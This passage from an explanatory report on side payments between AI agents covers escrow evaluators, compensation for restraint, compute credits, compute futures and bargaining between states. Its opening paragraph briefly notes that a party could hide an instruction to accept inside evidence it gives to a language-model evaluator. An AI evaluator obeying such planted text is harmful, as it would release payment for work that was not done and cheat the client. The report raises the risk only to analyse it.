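An evaluator can also be dishonest. Under ERC-8183 its ruling is final, and Crapis and colleagues recommend reputation records or staking for valuable jobs. Mao and colleagues regard the evaluator as a new target for attackers. If the evaluator is a language model, A might hide an instruction to accept in the evidence it submits.

Staking requires evaluators to deposit money that they lose if they rule badly. A contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion thread explained that the loss has to exceed the gain from corruption, and that assigning evaluators partly at random keeps clients from choosing their own. The stake has to cover all the jobs an evaluator is judging at once. A stake of $1,000 is ample for one $100 job, but an evaluator with 50 such jobs open could gain more than $1,000 by taking bribes on all of them. Staking also requires another judge to decide whether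 a ruling was bad. CryptoSlate noted that none of the proposed ways to verify results or back an evaluator's judgment has become a settled standard.

The sample code for ERC-8183 can pay the evaluator a share of the price, but only when it accepts the work. This gives the evaluator a reason to accept doubtful work, which raises r. Paying the same flat fee for either ruling would avoid this.

### Paying for restraint

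Moving the barge is a single act that the evaluator can check once. Many side payments are instead made in return for not doing something, such as not mooring in a certain place or not entering a market. Some of these agreements are illegal between rivals, but others are routine. Someone who sells a shop, for example, often promises the buyer not to open another one nearby for a few years.

Suppose B pays A $1,200 to keep A's barges away from the berth for a year, which costs A $60 a month. If the contract releases all the money at the start, A can moor there the next day. If it releases everything at the end, A bears the cost for a year and risks the whole $1,200 on one ruling. Releasing $100 after each month in which A has kept its promise is better. Each month is then a small job like the earlier one, and the same formula applies. Because the money is already in escrow, the deal doesn't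 unravel from the last month, as it did with the container batches.

Equal monthly releases fail if A has one very good opportunity to break its promise. If a customer offers A $500 one month to leave a barge at the berth, A loses only that month's $100 by accepting. To make accepting unprofitable, A must also have a deposit of at least $400 at stake, or $456 if q and r are each 0.05.

Evidence of restraint is also harder to gather. An evaluator can photograph a barge that has moved, but it has to keep watching to confirm that no barge came back. A firm that promised to stay out of a market might enter through a subsidiary, so the evaluator would have to watch the firm's subsidiaries too. Frequent checks make a lasting breach hard to hide. If each check misses half of all breaches, a breach that lasts through four independent checks has a one in sixteen chance of escaping notice. But frequent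 checks also produce more false alarms. If A is honest and has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm each month, its chance of at least one in a year is about 22 percent. One alarm should therefore cost A only that month's payment, and A should forfeit the whole deposit only after someone has examined the evidence more closely.

ERC-8183 handles one delivery per job, and a participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread has suggested linking jobs for work that continues over time. The berth could use twelve monthly jobs. Funding them all at once would cost B about $26 in lost interest if safe deposits pay 4 percent. Funding each month separately is cheaper, and it protects A well enough if A can return to the berth when B stops paying, but not if A has given something up for good, for instance by ending the lease on a crane it used there.

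Payments for restraint can also attract people who never meant to act. Once B is known to pay for an empty berth, other owners may threaten to moor there. Before making an offer, B's agent should ask for some sign that a firm would otherwise use the berth.

### Courts, banks and human escrow agents

People made payments conditional long before blockchains existed, and most large deals still rely on older methods.

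| Arrangement | What releases the money | What happens after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Contract enforced by a court | The payer pays, or a judge orders it to | The loser can appeal |
| Bank letter of credit | The seller presents the documents the buyer specified, such as a shipping receipt | The buyer usually has to sue the seller |
| Human escrow agent | Both parties agree, or the agent follows their written instructions | The agent usually holds the money until the parties settle or a court decides |
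| ERC-8183 contract | The evaluator accepts | The contract has no procedure for correcting it |

Unlike an escrow contract, a court can order A to move the barge, award B more than A deposited, and interpret terms that the parties wrote badly. A smart contract can only move the money it holds, so A will break its promise whenever that gains it more than it has in escrow. Courts, however, need to know who A is and to have some power over it. They are slow, and few firms would go to court over $100. Pagnia and colleagues add that the outcome of a lawsuit is uncertain and that it's often unclear what digital evidence a court will accept. There may also be no court to settle a dispute between states.

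A letter of credit resembles the signed records in the Agentic Settlement Protocol. The bank examines documents rather than the goods, so a seller who ships an empty container may still get paid if the documents are convincing. A human escrow agent can notice problems and ask questions, but charges for the time and may take days. When the parties disagree, a human agent tends to wait, while ERC-8183 returns the money to the client at the deadline.

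For a deal worth millions, firms can also combine the methods by signing an ordinary contract that names a court and using an escrow contract to carry out the routine payments. The court then has to deal only with mistakes and with losses larger than the deposits.

### When enforcement is perfect

Even if none of these difficulties existed and agents could bind their principals to any payment at no cost, the result could still be inefficient. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie show this in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005). In their model, each player first makes binding promises to pay the others amounts that depend on what everyone then does, and everyone knows what each outcome is worth to everyone else.

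Suppose A and B share a harbour channel that is filling with silt, and each can send a dredger at a cost of $5,000. If one dredger works, each firm gains $4,000. If both work, each gains $7,000. The table gives what A and B receive, in that order, under three sets of promises.

| Who sends a dredger | No promises | Each promises $2,000 if the other sends | A changes its promises |
|---|---|---|---|
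| Both | $2,000, $2,000 | $2,000, $2,000 | −$1,000, $5,000 |
| Only A | −$1,000, $4,000 | $1,000, $2,000 | $1,000, $2,000 |
| Only B | $4,000, −$1,000 | $2,000, $1,000 | $2,900, $100 |
| Neither | $0, $0 | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

Without promises, each firm does better by keeping its dredger at home whatever the other does, so neither sends one. The promises of $2,000 seem to fix this. If B sends its dredger, A now gets $2,000 whether or not it sends its own, and a slightly larger promise would make A better off sending it. Both firms can then send their dredgers and gain $2,000 each.

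A's agent can do better. In the last column, A replaces its promise of $2,000 with two others. It will pay B $1,100 if only B sends a dredger, and $5,000 if both firms do. The second promise makes it too expensive for A to send its own dredger. B then knows that A won't send one, so B sends its dredger and gains $100. A never has to pay the $5,000, and it gains $2,900 instead of $2,000.

B's agent can do the same. Whatever the other firm promises, an agent can cancel the effect by promising to hand the money back, and then add promises of its own that bring its firm $2,900. A fixed pair of promises is therefore stable only if each firm gets at least $2,900, which is impossible because the most they can gain together is $4,000. If both agents make promises like A's, only one dredger goes out, each firm wants the other to send it, and the total gain is $3,000.

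In other cases, having no promises is stable. Suppose a dredger costs $7,000, and each firm gains $3,000 if one dredger is sent and $8,000 if two are. If both firms sent dredgers, each would come out $1,000 ahead. But suppose A expects no promise from B. A would have to pay B $4,000 to send a dredger alone, which would bring A only $3,000. If A sent a dredger too, it would have to pay B $2,000 to join in, which is more than the $1,000 A would gain. So A promises nothing, and B reasons in the same way.

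In these examples each firm makes its promises separately. Two agents can avoid the problem with one contract that takes effect only when both have signed it and paid a deposit. In the first example, suppose each firm deposits $3,000 and forfeits it to the other if it doesn't send its dredger. Each firm then does better by sending its dredger, whatever the other does. Either agent could still register extra promises elsewhere, but with $3,000 at stake none of them would raise its firm's gain above $2,000.

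An agent can still gain by making a one-sided promise before the talks begin. If A has already bound itself to pay B $1,100 for dredging alone, A gets $2,900 if the talks fail, so it can demand at least that much in the joint contract. Both dredgers still go out, but B's share of the $4,000 is at most $1,100.

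## Compute and compute credits

Many firms that build or use AI spend a large part of their budgets on compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Another party could pay such a firm in compute instead of dollars, usually with a compute credit, which is a claim on a provider's computing service. A provider with idle chips can often serve a credit for less than the recipient would pay for the same service. The credit may then be worth more to the recipient than it costs the payer. A dollar transfer between two principals who value money linearly cannot do this. The size of the difference depends on the credit's terms and what the recipient can do with it.

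### Dollars, tokens and hours

A credit can entitle its holder to a dollar amount of service, a number of tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write, and that providers charge for) or a number of hours on a particular chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200, are among the GPUs whose rental prices analysts follow most closely.

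The rent for an H100 reached $8 an hour in early 2024, fell below $2 in late 2025 and had risen to $2.77 by October 2026, according to Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*. The table compares two promises that started with the same value.

| Date | Rent per H100 hour | Value of 1,000 H100 hours | H100 hours that $8,000 of service buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | $8 | $8,000 | 1,000 |
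| Late 2025 | Under $2 | Under $2,000 | Over 4,000 |
| October 2026 | $2.77 | $2,770 | About 2,890 |

A recipient who wanted to replace ordinary spending would have done much better with the dollar claim, but one with a fixed job to run might still prefer hours. If the job needed 10,000 H100 hours, a promise of those hours made in late 2025 would have covered it a year later, but a promise of $20,000 would not, because rents rose by more than a third.

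Better hardware reduces the value of a claim on older chips by an amount that depends on the recipient's work. An H100 rents for $2.77 an hour and a B200 for $5.86. If the B200 does a recipient's work three times as fast, the recipient can replace an H100 hour for about $1.95 and will value the claim at that instead of the rental price. A claim specified only in "GPU hours" is worse, since the issuer can deliver its oldest chips.

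Tokens are harder to value because a token is not a fixed amount of work. OpenAI charged $60 for a million output tokens of GPT-4 at its launch in March 2023, and $10 for a million output tokens of GPT-5, a much stronger model, in August 2025. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models from $75 to $25 in November 2025. A promise of 100 million output tokens was therefore worth $6,000 with GPT-4 in 2023, but $1,000 with GPT-5 two years later. Newer models may also write thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning before they answer, so the price of an answer can fall much less than the price of a token.

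Providers also retire old models, so a contract for tokens should name a replacement or promise tokens from the provider's best model at the time of use. Under the second option, the issuer bears the risk that its best model becomes more expensive to run.

A credit denominated in dollars can lose value because the issuer sets the prices. If a provider doubled its prices, a $1,000 credit would buy half as much. Competition limits this risk only if the recipient can switch providers, but the credit can be spent with only one.

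### What the providers' terms allow

The large providers have similar standard credit terms. Prepaid credits from OpenAI and Anthropic expire a year after purchase and cannot be refunded or transferred to others. OpenAI's terms also bar customers from exchanging credits for cash.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud give promotional credits, often to start-ups. The credits have no cash value, expire on a set date, and cover only the services the provider lists. Google's free trial, for example, gives new customers $300 in credits to use within 90 days. AWS lets accounts within one organisation share credits but forbids customers from selling them.

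If firm B holds $700 of unused OpenAI credit, it therefore cannot use that credit to pay firm A for the crane slot. B could run A's computing jobs on its own account, but A would have to trust B with its data, and the provider's terms might forbid this. B could also pay A's bill with the provider, but then it might as well send A dollars. People sell credits at a discount on grey markets, but the buyers risk losing their accounts. In practice, only the provider can readily pay with its own credits.

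AWS makes a partial exception by letting customers sell some unused reservations for server time on its marketplace, for a fee of 12 percent of the upfront price. A reservation covers particular machines, so it may be useless to a recipient whose software needs different ones.

Large customers negotiate their own contracts, and a provider that wants to use credits as compensation could let the recipient sell them or carry them over. But providers have reason not to make credits freely transferable, because the credits would compete with the provider's own sales and might bring it under the rules for companies that issue electronic money.

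### A million-dollar credit

The non-transfer and expiry rules limit what the recipient can do with a large credit. Suppose an AI provider wants a robotics firm to give up its place in the queue for an electricity grid connection, and offers the firm a $1 million credit that expires in a year. The firm had planned to spend $600,000 on compute that year, and values any use beyond its plans at 30 cents on the dollar.

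The first $600,000 of credit replaces money the firm would have spent, so it is as good as cash. The remaining $400,000 is worth $120,000, and the total is $720,000. In general, if C is the size of the credit, S is the planned spending and k is the value of a dollar of extra use,

value = C, if C is at most S
value = S + k(C − S), if C is larger

A compute credit's value to the recipient rises in proportion to its amount as long as it replaces compute the recipient already planned to buy. Beyond that point, each additional unit of credit is worth less. The figures below assume that serving the credit costs the provider half its face value.

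| Credit | Worth to the firm | Per dollar of credit | Cost of serving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $300,000 | $1.00 | $150,000 |
| $600,000 | $600,000 | $1.00 | $300,000 |
| $1 million | $720,000 | $0.72 | $500,000 |
| $2 million | $1,020,000 | $0.51 | $1 million |

The $1 million credit is worth $220,000 more to the firm than it costs the provider. All of that gain comes from the first $600,000. After that, each dollar of credit costs the provider 50 cents and is worth 30 cents to the firm. The provider would do better to offer $600,000 in credits and $120,000 in cash, which the firm values equally and which costs $420,000 instead of $500,000.

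The calculation also assumes that the firm would have bought its compute elsewhere. If it would have spent the $600,000 with this provider anyway, the provider loses the $300,000 profit on those sales. The $1 million credit then costs the provider $800,000, more than paying $720,000 in cash. Credits cost less than cash only if less than about 73 percent of the planned spending would have gone to the provider, so they are better suited to paying a rival's customers than the provider's own.

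The provider's cost also depends on whether it has idle chips. If its chips are fully booked, it could have sold every hour it gives the firm, so the credit costs it close to the full $1 million.

Many large customers get a discount that may not apply to credits. If the firm usually pays 20 percent below list price but the provider deducts credits at list price, replacing $600,000 of spending uses up $750,000 of credit, and the full $1 million of credit is worth $675,000 to the firm. Moving software from another provider to use the credits may cost tens of thousands of dollars in engineers' time, which would reduce their value further.

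When a firm is unsure how much compute it will need, a credit starts to fall below face value at a smaller size, and does so more gradually. If the firm is equally likely to need $400,000 or $800,000 of compute, a $600,000 credit is worth $460,000 in the first case and $600,000 in the second, or $530,000 on average. The credit is worth less than its face value even though it matches the firm's average spending.

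The credit loses most of its value because it expires. If it didn't expire, a firm that kept spending at the same rate would use the whole million in 20 months, and the credit would be worth only slightly less than its face value because of lost interest.

A principal values each extra dollar of a money payment less once the payment is large relative to its wealth. For compute credits, this drop begins once the payment is large relative to what the principal planned to spend on compute, which may be nothing even if the principal is rich. A company that trains large models may treat a $1 million credit as cash, while a law firm worth far more than the robotics firm might value even the first dollar of it at 30 cents. A start-up that planned to spend only $600,000 because it had no more money would value extra compute highly, but would be at least as happy with dollars.

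An agent that counts credits at face value will make bad deals. If the robotics firm needed at least $800,000 to give up its place in the queue, such an agent would accept the $1 million credit and leave its principal $80,000 worse off. The principal should tell its agent how much compute it plans to buy. The agent should keep that figure private, because the other side could use it to work out how little credit it needs to offer.

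### Delivering compute and checking it

Compute can't be stored like oil, because an hour on an idle chip is lost. A promise of 1,000 GPU hours is therefore incomplete without a schedule. It might mean one chip for six weeks or a thousand linked chips for one hour, and a firm that wants to train a large model can do little with one chip. The recipient also has to have its data and software ready when the hours begin.

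An escrow contract can't hold computing time either, only money or a promise. A provider that pays in compute usually delivers it over weeks or months, and can stop if the recipient breaks its side of the deal. This suits deals in which the recipient must keep refraining from something, but it is risky for a recipient that has already done its part, such as the robotics firm once it has left the queue.

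Providers sometimes cut customers off. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding software maker Windsurf, Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to its models with a few days' notice. A recipient of compute credits can ask for a clause that converts unused credits into cash if the provider withdraws access. Without that clause, the recipient may be left with nothing. If the provider goes bankrupt, a credit holder will usually have to wait for repayment with the other unsecured creditors.

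The service may also be worse than the recipient expected. In *Precios de GPU*, a video about GPU prices by the cloud company Akamai, an Akamai executive points out that providers renting out the same model of chip differ in their service guarantees, their stock of spares and how quickly they replace broken parts. A customer of a badly run provider could be offline for weeks. Akamai has an interest in saying this because it sells a more expensive kind of service, but an hourly price alone is not evidence against the argument.

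An agent paid in rented chip time can measure the chip's speed with a standard test. If the chip reaches 85 percent of its normal speed, 1,000 hours on it are worth about 850 hours at normal speed. The agent should repeat the test at random times, because the provider could supply a fast machine on the first day and a shared one later.

If the provider runs the job itself and returns the results, the recipient can repeat a random sample. If the provider faked one task in ten, 30 random checks have about a 4 percent chance of finding no fakes. Most of the work in running an AI model is multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers). In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that checks a claimed product with less computation than repeating the multiplication.

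1. The recipient picks a random list of zeros and ones, r.
2. It multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r and compares the two answers.

If C is wrong, the answers differ at least half the time. Twenty rounds with new lists reduce the chance of missing an error to less than one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the twenty rounds take about 0.6 percent as many multiplications as recomputing C the ordinary way. GPUs round their numbers, so the test has to allow small differences, which a cheat might exploit.

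A recipient paid in tokens sees only the text that comes back, and might not notice if a provider saved money by answering with a smaller or compressed version of the model it promised. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They repeatedly sent the same prompts to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and to reference copies of those models. For 11 of the services, the two sets of answers could not plausibly have come from the same source. The test needs a trustworthy copy of the model to compare with, and if only the developer runs a model, only the developer has such a copy.

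### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), a Commerce Department rule of 16 November 2026 also stops Chinese firms from renting the most advanced Nvidia hardware in data centres abroad. Ten days later, Nvidia reportedly told partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. The article is a republished market commentary and not a strong source for the details of the rule.

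If the rule works as described, a provider that promised in October to give a Chinese firm a year of such computing time could no longer lawfully deliver it in December. A dollar payment to the same firm might still be legal. The parties could agree at the start that the provider will owe a fixed sum of money instead if the law blocks delivery, provided the payment is lawful.

The controls also make compute worth more to some recipients than it costs the payer. Freedom Bunker, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that a server with eight B300 chips, a newer model than the B200, costs about $3 million in China and between $770,000 and $1.2 million in the United States. At American rental rates, $3 million would rent eight B300s around the clock for about six years, probably longer than the chips will be useful. A side payment in these servers would be worth two and a half to four times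 as much to a Chinese recipient as it cost the payer. No other medium in this comparison offers so large a gain, but the law forbids this one because American officials don't want the recipient to have the chips.

Used B300 systems have come up for sale in other countries as operators in Southeast Asia reduce their exposure. American B300 rents fell by about 7 percent between October and late November, to $7.19 an hour. The rule may have contributed to the fall. If so, it also reduced the value of claims on B300 hours held by firms with no connection to China.

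An agent that offers compute has to know the recipient's nationality, who owns the recipient, and where the machines are. In September 2025, Anthropic went further than the law required and stopped serving companies, wherever they are based, that are majority-owned by entities in China and other countries where it doesn't offer its models. A recipient that changes owners halfway through a deal could lose the rest of its payment.

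### A public price

Two parties who agree on "$700 worth of H100 time at the market price" may still disagree about the number of hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53. The $700 would buy about 255 hours at the lower price and 198 at the higher one.

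Several companies publish reference prices that a contract could name. Silicon Data produces daily rental indices for individual chips, and its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tracks the average price of a million tokens across model providers. Around the start of December 2026, S&P Global Energy began publishing daily US prices for four Nvidia chips under its Platts brand. It quotes them per GPU hour and per million output tokens, with separate prices for service that the provider may interrupt.

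Exchanges also want to sell compute futures, contracts that fix today the price of compute at a later date. In May 2026 the exchange operator CME Group (2026) announced a plan to launch them with Silicon Data. In August it set the launch for 5 October, pending regulatory review, with one contract for the H100 chip and another for the B200. Each contract represents a month's rent of one chip, about $2,020 for an H100 at October's prices. The contracts would run up to three years ahead and pay out in cash.

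Such futures would let the recipient of a payment in hours fix the payment's value. A firm due to receive 730 H100 hours next month could sell one contract. If the rent then fell from $2.77 to $2.00, the hours would lose about $560 in value and the contract would gain about the same. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* notes that the protection is imperfect if the index does not follow the price of the capacity the firm uses. Because the contract pays cash, it also doesn't guarantee that the firm can find chips during a shortage.

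The launch did not happen in October. In August, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures exchanges, published its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). The CFTC's preliminary view was that compute may not yet be uniform or widely traded enough to support such contracts. Buyers and sellers mostly negotiate prices privately, prices differ greatly between providers and regions, and a few dominant companies might be able to influence them.

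On 21 September the CFTC told CME that its compute futures raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review to 9 November (金融界, 2026, *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*). CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected that the prediction market Kalshi already offered something similar (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). More than 100 responses arrived (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

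The regulator then asked for more time. In a letter of 4 November, CME agreed to another 60 days on condition that no other regulated exchange could list similar contracts in the meantime, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), citing The Information and the Financial Times. The review would then end in early January, so the contracts had no approval at the beginning of December 2026, and trading could start in early 2027 at the soonest.

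The main dispute is over manipulation. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, warned the CFTC that an index built from small, short-term rentals would be cheap to distort. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, pointed out that linked companies could trade with each other to create an impression of demand, much as some sellers pay themselves on x402. The parties to a side payment tied to an index would also have a reason to manipulate it. A provider that owed a rival $50 million of H100 time at the index price could deliver about 5 percent fewer hours if it raised the index by 5 percent.

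In 1999 traders tried to create a market in internet bandwidth, which, like compute, is lost if it isn't used. Al Bayan reports that they struggled to agree on a standard because quality and reliability varied so much, and the effort collapsed with its backer, the energy company Enron. Chips also go out of date quickly, and Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that two investors passed on start-ups in this field because the shortage of compute may not last.

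### Shares and warrants for compute

Some of the largest deals in AI combine compute with shares in one of the companies, as when an investor pays for shares partly in compute. Much of the $10 billion or so that Microsoft agreed to invest in OpenAI in 2023 reportedly took the form of cloud computing, not cash. The valuation above applies to these deals too. A start-up that sells shares for a $1 million credit worth $720,000 to it has in effect sold them at a 28 percent discount.

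In other deals, the seller of compute gives shares to the buyer. In March 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave agreed to issue $350 million of its shares to OpenAI alongside a computing contract worth up to $11.9 billion. That October, the chip maker AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million new AMD shares for one cent each. In return, OpenAI agreed to deploy AMD chips that use 6 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors.

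OpenAI receives the shares in stages. It earns the first batch when it deploys the first gigawatt, and later ones as its purchases grow to six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach rising targets, up to $600 for the final batch, and OpenAI has to meet technical and commercial milestones. All the shares would have been worth about $26 billion at the price of about $165 before the announcement, and would be worth $96 billion at $600.

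AMD pays no cash. The warrant would instead dilute its existing shareholders, leaving them with about 91 percent of the company. They gain if the deal raises AMD's value by more than about 10 percent, and investors seemed to expect that, since the shares rose about 24 percent on the day of the announcement. If OpenAI never deploys the chips, their stake is not diluted. The warrant is therefore a conditional side payment, and most of the deployment condition can be checked with a power meter.

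The payment is worth less to the recipient than its average value, because it pays out when demand for AI is strong and OpenAI probably has plenty of other income, and fails when demand is weak and money is scarce. Suppose strong and weak demand are equally likely, and a smaller firm will otherwise have $20 million if demand is strong and $5 million if it is weak. With logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth four times as much to the firm in the weak case. Shares that bring it $2 million only in the strong case have an average value of $1 million, but the firm would rather have a certain $400,000.

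Conditional shares can still be better than cash when the recipient controls the condition. A buyer that knows it will install the chips will value the warrant more highly than an outsider would, and the seller gives up no shares if the buyer never installs them. But because the shares are earned in stages, a buyer that has deployed 0.9 gigawatts has earned nothing, and deploying another 0.1 may be worth billions to it. That gives it a reason to install the last chips quickly, even if it doesn't need them yet.

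Agents could negotiate such terms, but they couldn't complete the payment alone. A company's board normally has to approve new shares. Under American securities law, the recipient of privately placed shares usually has to wait at least six months before selling them to the public.

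## Land, resources and other payments in kind between states

A firm can usually sue if another firm fails to deliver the shares or computing time it promised, but a state usually cannot sue another state, because the International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states have consented. The court also has no police to enforce its rulings. Even when AI agents negotiate in place of diplomats, a state therefore has to judge whether the other side will still gain from keeping the bargain in later years.

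States can also pay with more things than firms can. Besides money, they can offer land, mining rights, fuel, weapons or recognition of a border. Some of these payments strengthen the recipient, which affects later bargains between the two states.

### Why rivals should be able to pay instead of fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when both would do better to agree in advance on a result like the one they expect from war and avoid the losses of fighting. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and each side loses 10 in the fighting. With even odds, each expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from a war. Any division that gives A between 40 and 60 leaves neither worse off than fighting. In general, if A wins with probability p and the losses of A and B from fighting equal fractions a and b of the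 prize's value, the acceptable divisions give A a share between p − a and p + b.

For this result, Fearon has to assume that the states agree on the odds, do not enjoy gambling, and can divide the prize.

States often disagree about the odds. If each thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each expects 70 from a war, and no division of 100 satisfies both. Fearon argues that rational states disagree in this way because each knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Before the war of 1904, Japan couldn't convince Russia by telling it how good the Japanese forces were, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

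If two states can't divide a prize, side payments should help, because one state could take all of it and pay the other. Fearon notes that princes often bought, sold and partitioned land before the age of nationalism, and that President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. He therefore considers indivisible prizes a possible but unconvincing cause of war. He thinks domestic politics is usually the reason leaders fail to split a prize or pay for it.

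Paying in instalments can prevent a war that a single payment would not. If A pays B 50 in gold at once, B can keep the gold and still attack, which would bring it another 40 on average. A would do better to pay rent of 2 a year, which is also worth 50 at an interest rate of 4 percent. By attacking, B would then give up 50 to gain 40. If A stopped paying, it would risk a war that would leave it with 40 instead of 50. Rent works like the staged release of money from escrow, but needs no third party. It stops working if the odds of winning a war change much, for example because B spends the rent on weapons.

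### Powell's reply about indivisible prizes

The political scientist Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that two states can reach a bargain over an indivisible prize even without money, by agreeing to a lottery with the same odds as the war. In the example, tossing a coin for the territory gives each side 50 on average, compared with 40 from fighting.

After the toss, the loser has nothing but can still expect 40 from a war, so it has a reason to break the agreement. Powell compares this with arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of going to court only if the loser can't ignore the ruling. He concludes that disputes that seem to arise from an indivisible prize are really commitment problems, in which the states can't bind themselves to a deal that both prefer to war.

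If indivisibility were the obstacle, any payment that can be divided into small units would remove it. A commitment problem instead calls for a payment that gives both sides a continuing reason to keep the deal, as rent does.

### A payment that makes the recipient stronger

Suppose B wants to compensate A for an unrelated favour and offers it a hill. As farmland the hill is worth 5 to either state, but it also overlooks the only road into the disputed territory. Holding the hill would raise A's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.7.

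| | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A can secure by fighting | 40 | 60 |
| B can secure by fighting | 40 | 20 |
| A's share in a peaceful division | 40 to 60 | 60 to 80 |

B can now secure 20 less than before, so it loses 25 by giving up the hill, not 5. A gains that 20 as well as the farmland. If B owes A a favour worth 5, it should repay it with something else.

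A might promise to ignore the hill's military value and keep to an even division. But once A holds the hill, it can demand more, and B will give way because B's alternative is now worth only 20. B can foresee this, so the promise is worth little to it. Fearon stresses that this can happen even if neither state is deceitful or unusually greedy. The two states may understand each other's motives perfectly.

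He applies the argument to Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns feared that Stalin would use the advantage the islands gave him to demand more. He had offered Finland about twice as much land elsewhere as he asked for in total, but that land was remote. The war that followed did great harm to both countries.

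Powell shows how large a shift in power has to be before no promise can work. After the transfer, A can get 60 by fighting, so even a generous A can't credibly promise to leave B more than 40. That is exactly what B can get by fighting now, so the example is on the borderline. If the hill raised A's chance to 0.8, A could secure 70 and credibly leave B at most 30. B would then fight sooner than hand over the hill. When both states care about the future almost as much as the present, bargaining fails if

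increase in what A can secure > total prize − what A and B can each secure now

The right-hand side is 100 − 40 − 40 = 20, the amount the states save by not fighting. The left-hand side is 20 for the first hill and 30 for the second.

The same reasoning applies if A grows stronger without any transfer. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise to 0.8 next year, and the territory produces 4 a year. A can offer B this year's 4 and, from next year, a share worth at most 30. B can get 40 by attacking now, which is worth 41.6 a year later at 4 percent interest. To keep the peace, A would have to add nearly 8 in money. A neutral party would have to hold the money until the year was over, because otherwise B could take it and attack anyway. A poor state that is growing stronger may be unable to raise that much.

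States have found several ways to limit these shifts. In the eighteenth century, powers that gained land often let their rivals gain some too, a practice diplomats called compensation, which Fearon interprets as a way to avoid preventive war. The land often came from a third state, as in 1772, when Russia, Prussia and Austria each took part of Poland to keep the balance among themselves. Another method is to reduce the land's military value. When Israel returned the Sinai peninsula to Egypt between 1979 and 1982, it withdrew in stages, the treaty limited Egyptian forces there, and international observers have watched the area since.

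Handing over land in small pieces can also help states avoid war. In a later model by Fearon, which Powell describes, A's strength rises smoothly with the land it holds. A makes one demand after another, each just small enough for B to accept, so B keeps losing land but the states never fight. War breaks out only if some piece, such as a mountain pass, produces a sudden jump in strength. In Fearon's version, even a small jump is enough if the states are very patient. Powell finds that if war destroys a fixed share of the prize, only a large jump leads to war.

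Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. If B couldn't trust A's promises before a war, it is unclear why B should trust them in a peace treaty, unless the war has destroyed one side or changed the balance of power.

### Chips and energy

Computer chips raise the same difficulty as the hill, because a state can use them to design weapons or attack networks as well as to run businesses. Suppose that a shipment costs the payer 5, is worth 15 to the recipient's economy, and raises the recipient's chance of winning a later conflict from 0.5 to 0.7. The payer loses 25 in all, 5 from the shipment and 20 from its lower chance of winning. An agent that counted only the 5 would trade the chips for a concession worth 10, leaving its state 15 worse off. Restricted servers would therefore make a worse payment than their high price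 in China suggests.

Chips are a safer form of payment than strategic hills. They become obsolete within years, so the power they give the recipient may fade unless it uses them to build a lasting lead. The payer can also keep the chips at home and provide access that it can withdraw, although the recipient still benefits while access lasts. The payer should also collect the recipient's side of the bargain first, because a stronger recipient has less reason to keep its remaining promises.

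A supplier of gas or electricity can likewise stop deliveries, but it cannot easily take back a power station it built in the recipient's country. Being able to cut off fuel gives the supplier power over the recipient. A recipient that closes its own mines or plants because it has a cheap foreign supply may have to make concessions later to keep that supply.

A state can make some materials unfit for weapons before delivering them. From 1993 to 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. Nobody could turn the fuel back into warheads without enriching it again. Military uses are harder to remove from chips. After the American export controls of 2022, Nvidia designed slower chips for China, and a year later the United States restricted those too.

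### What the United States has paid for territory

States have often sold land they found hard to defend or no longer needed. The table shows three purchases by the United States, with the price per acre calculated from the total price.

| Purchase | Price | How the United States paid | Price per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, from France, 1803 | $15 million | $11.25 million in government bonds, and the rest by taking over debts that France owed to Americans | About 3 cents |
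| Alaska, from Russia, 1867 | $7.2 million | Gold | About 2 cents |
| Danish West Indies (now the US Virgin Islands), from Denmark, 1917 | $25 million | Gold, together with a declaration accepting Danish claims in Greenland | About $290 |

The United States paid about ten thousand times as much per acre for the Danish West Indies as for Louisiana, partly because the islands had a good harbour near the approaches to the Panama Canal. Their area alone was not enough to set a fair price.

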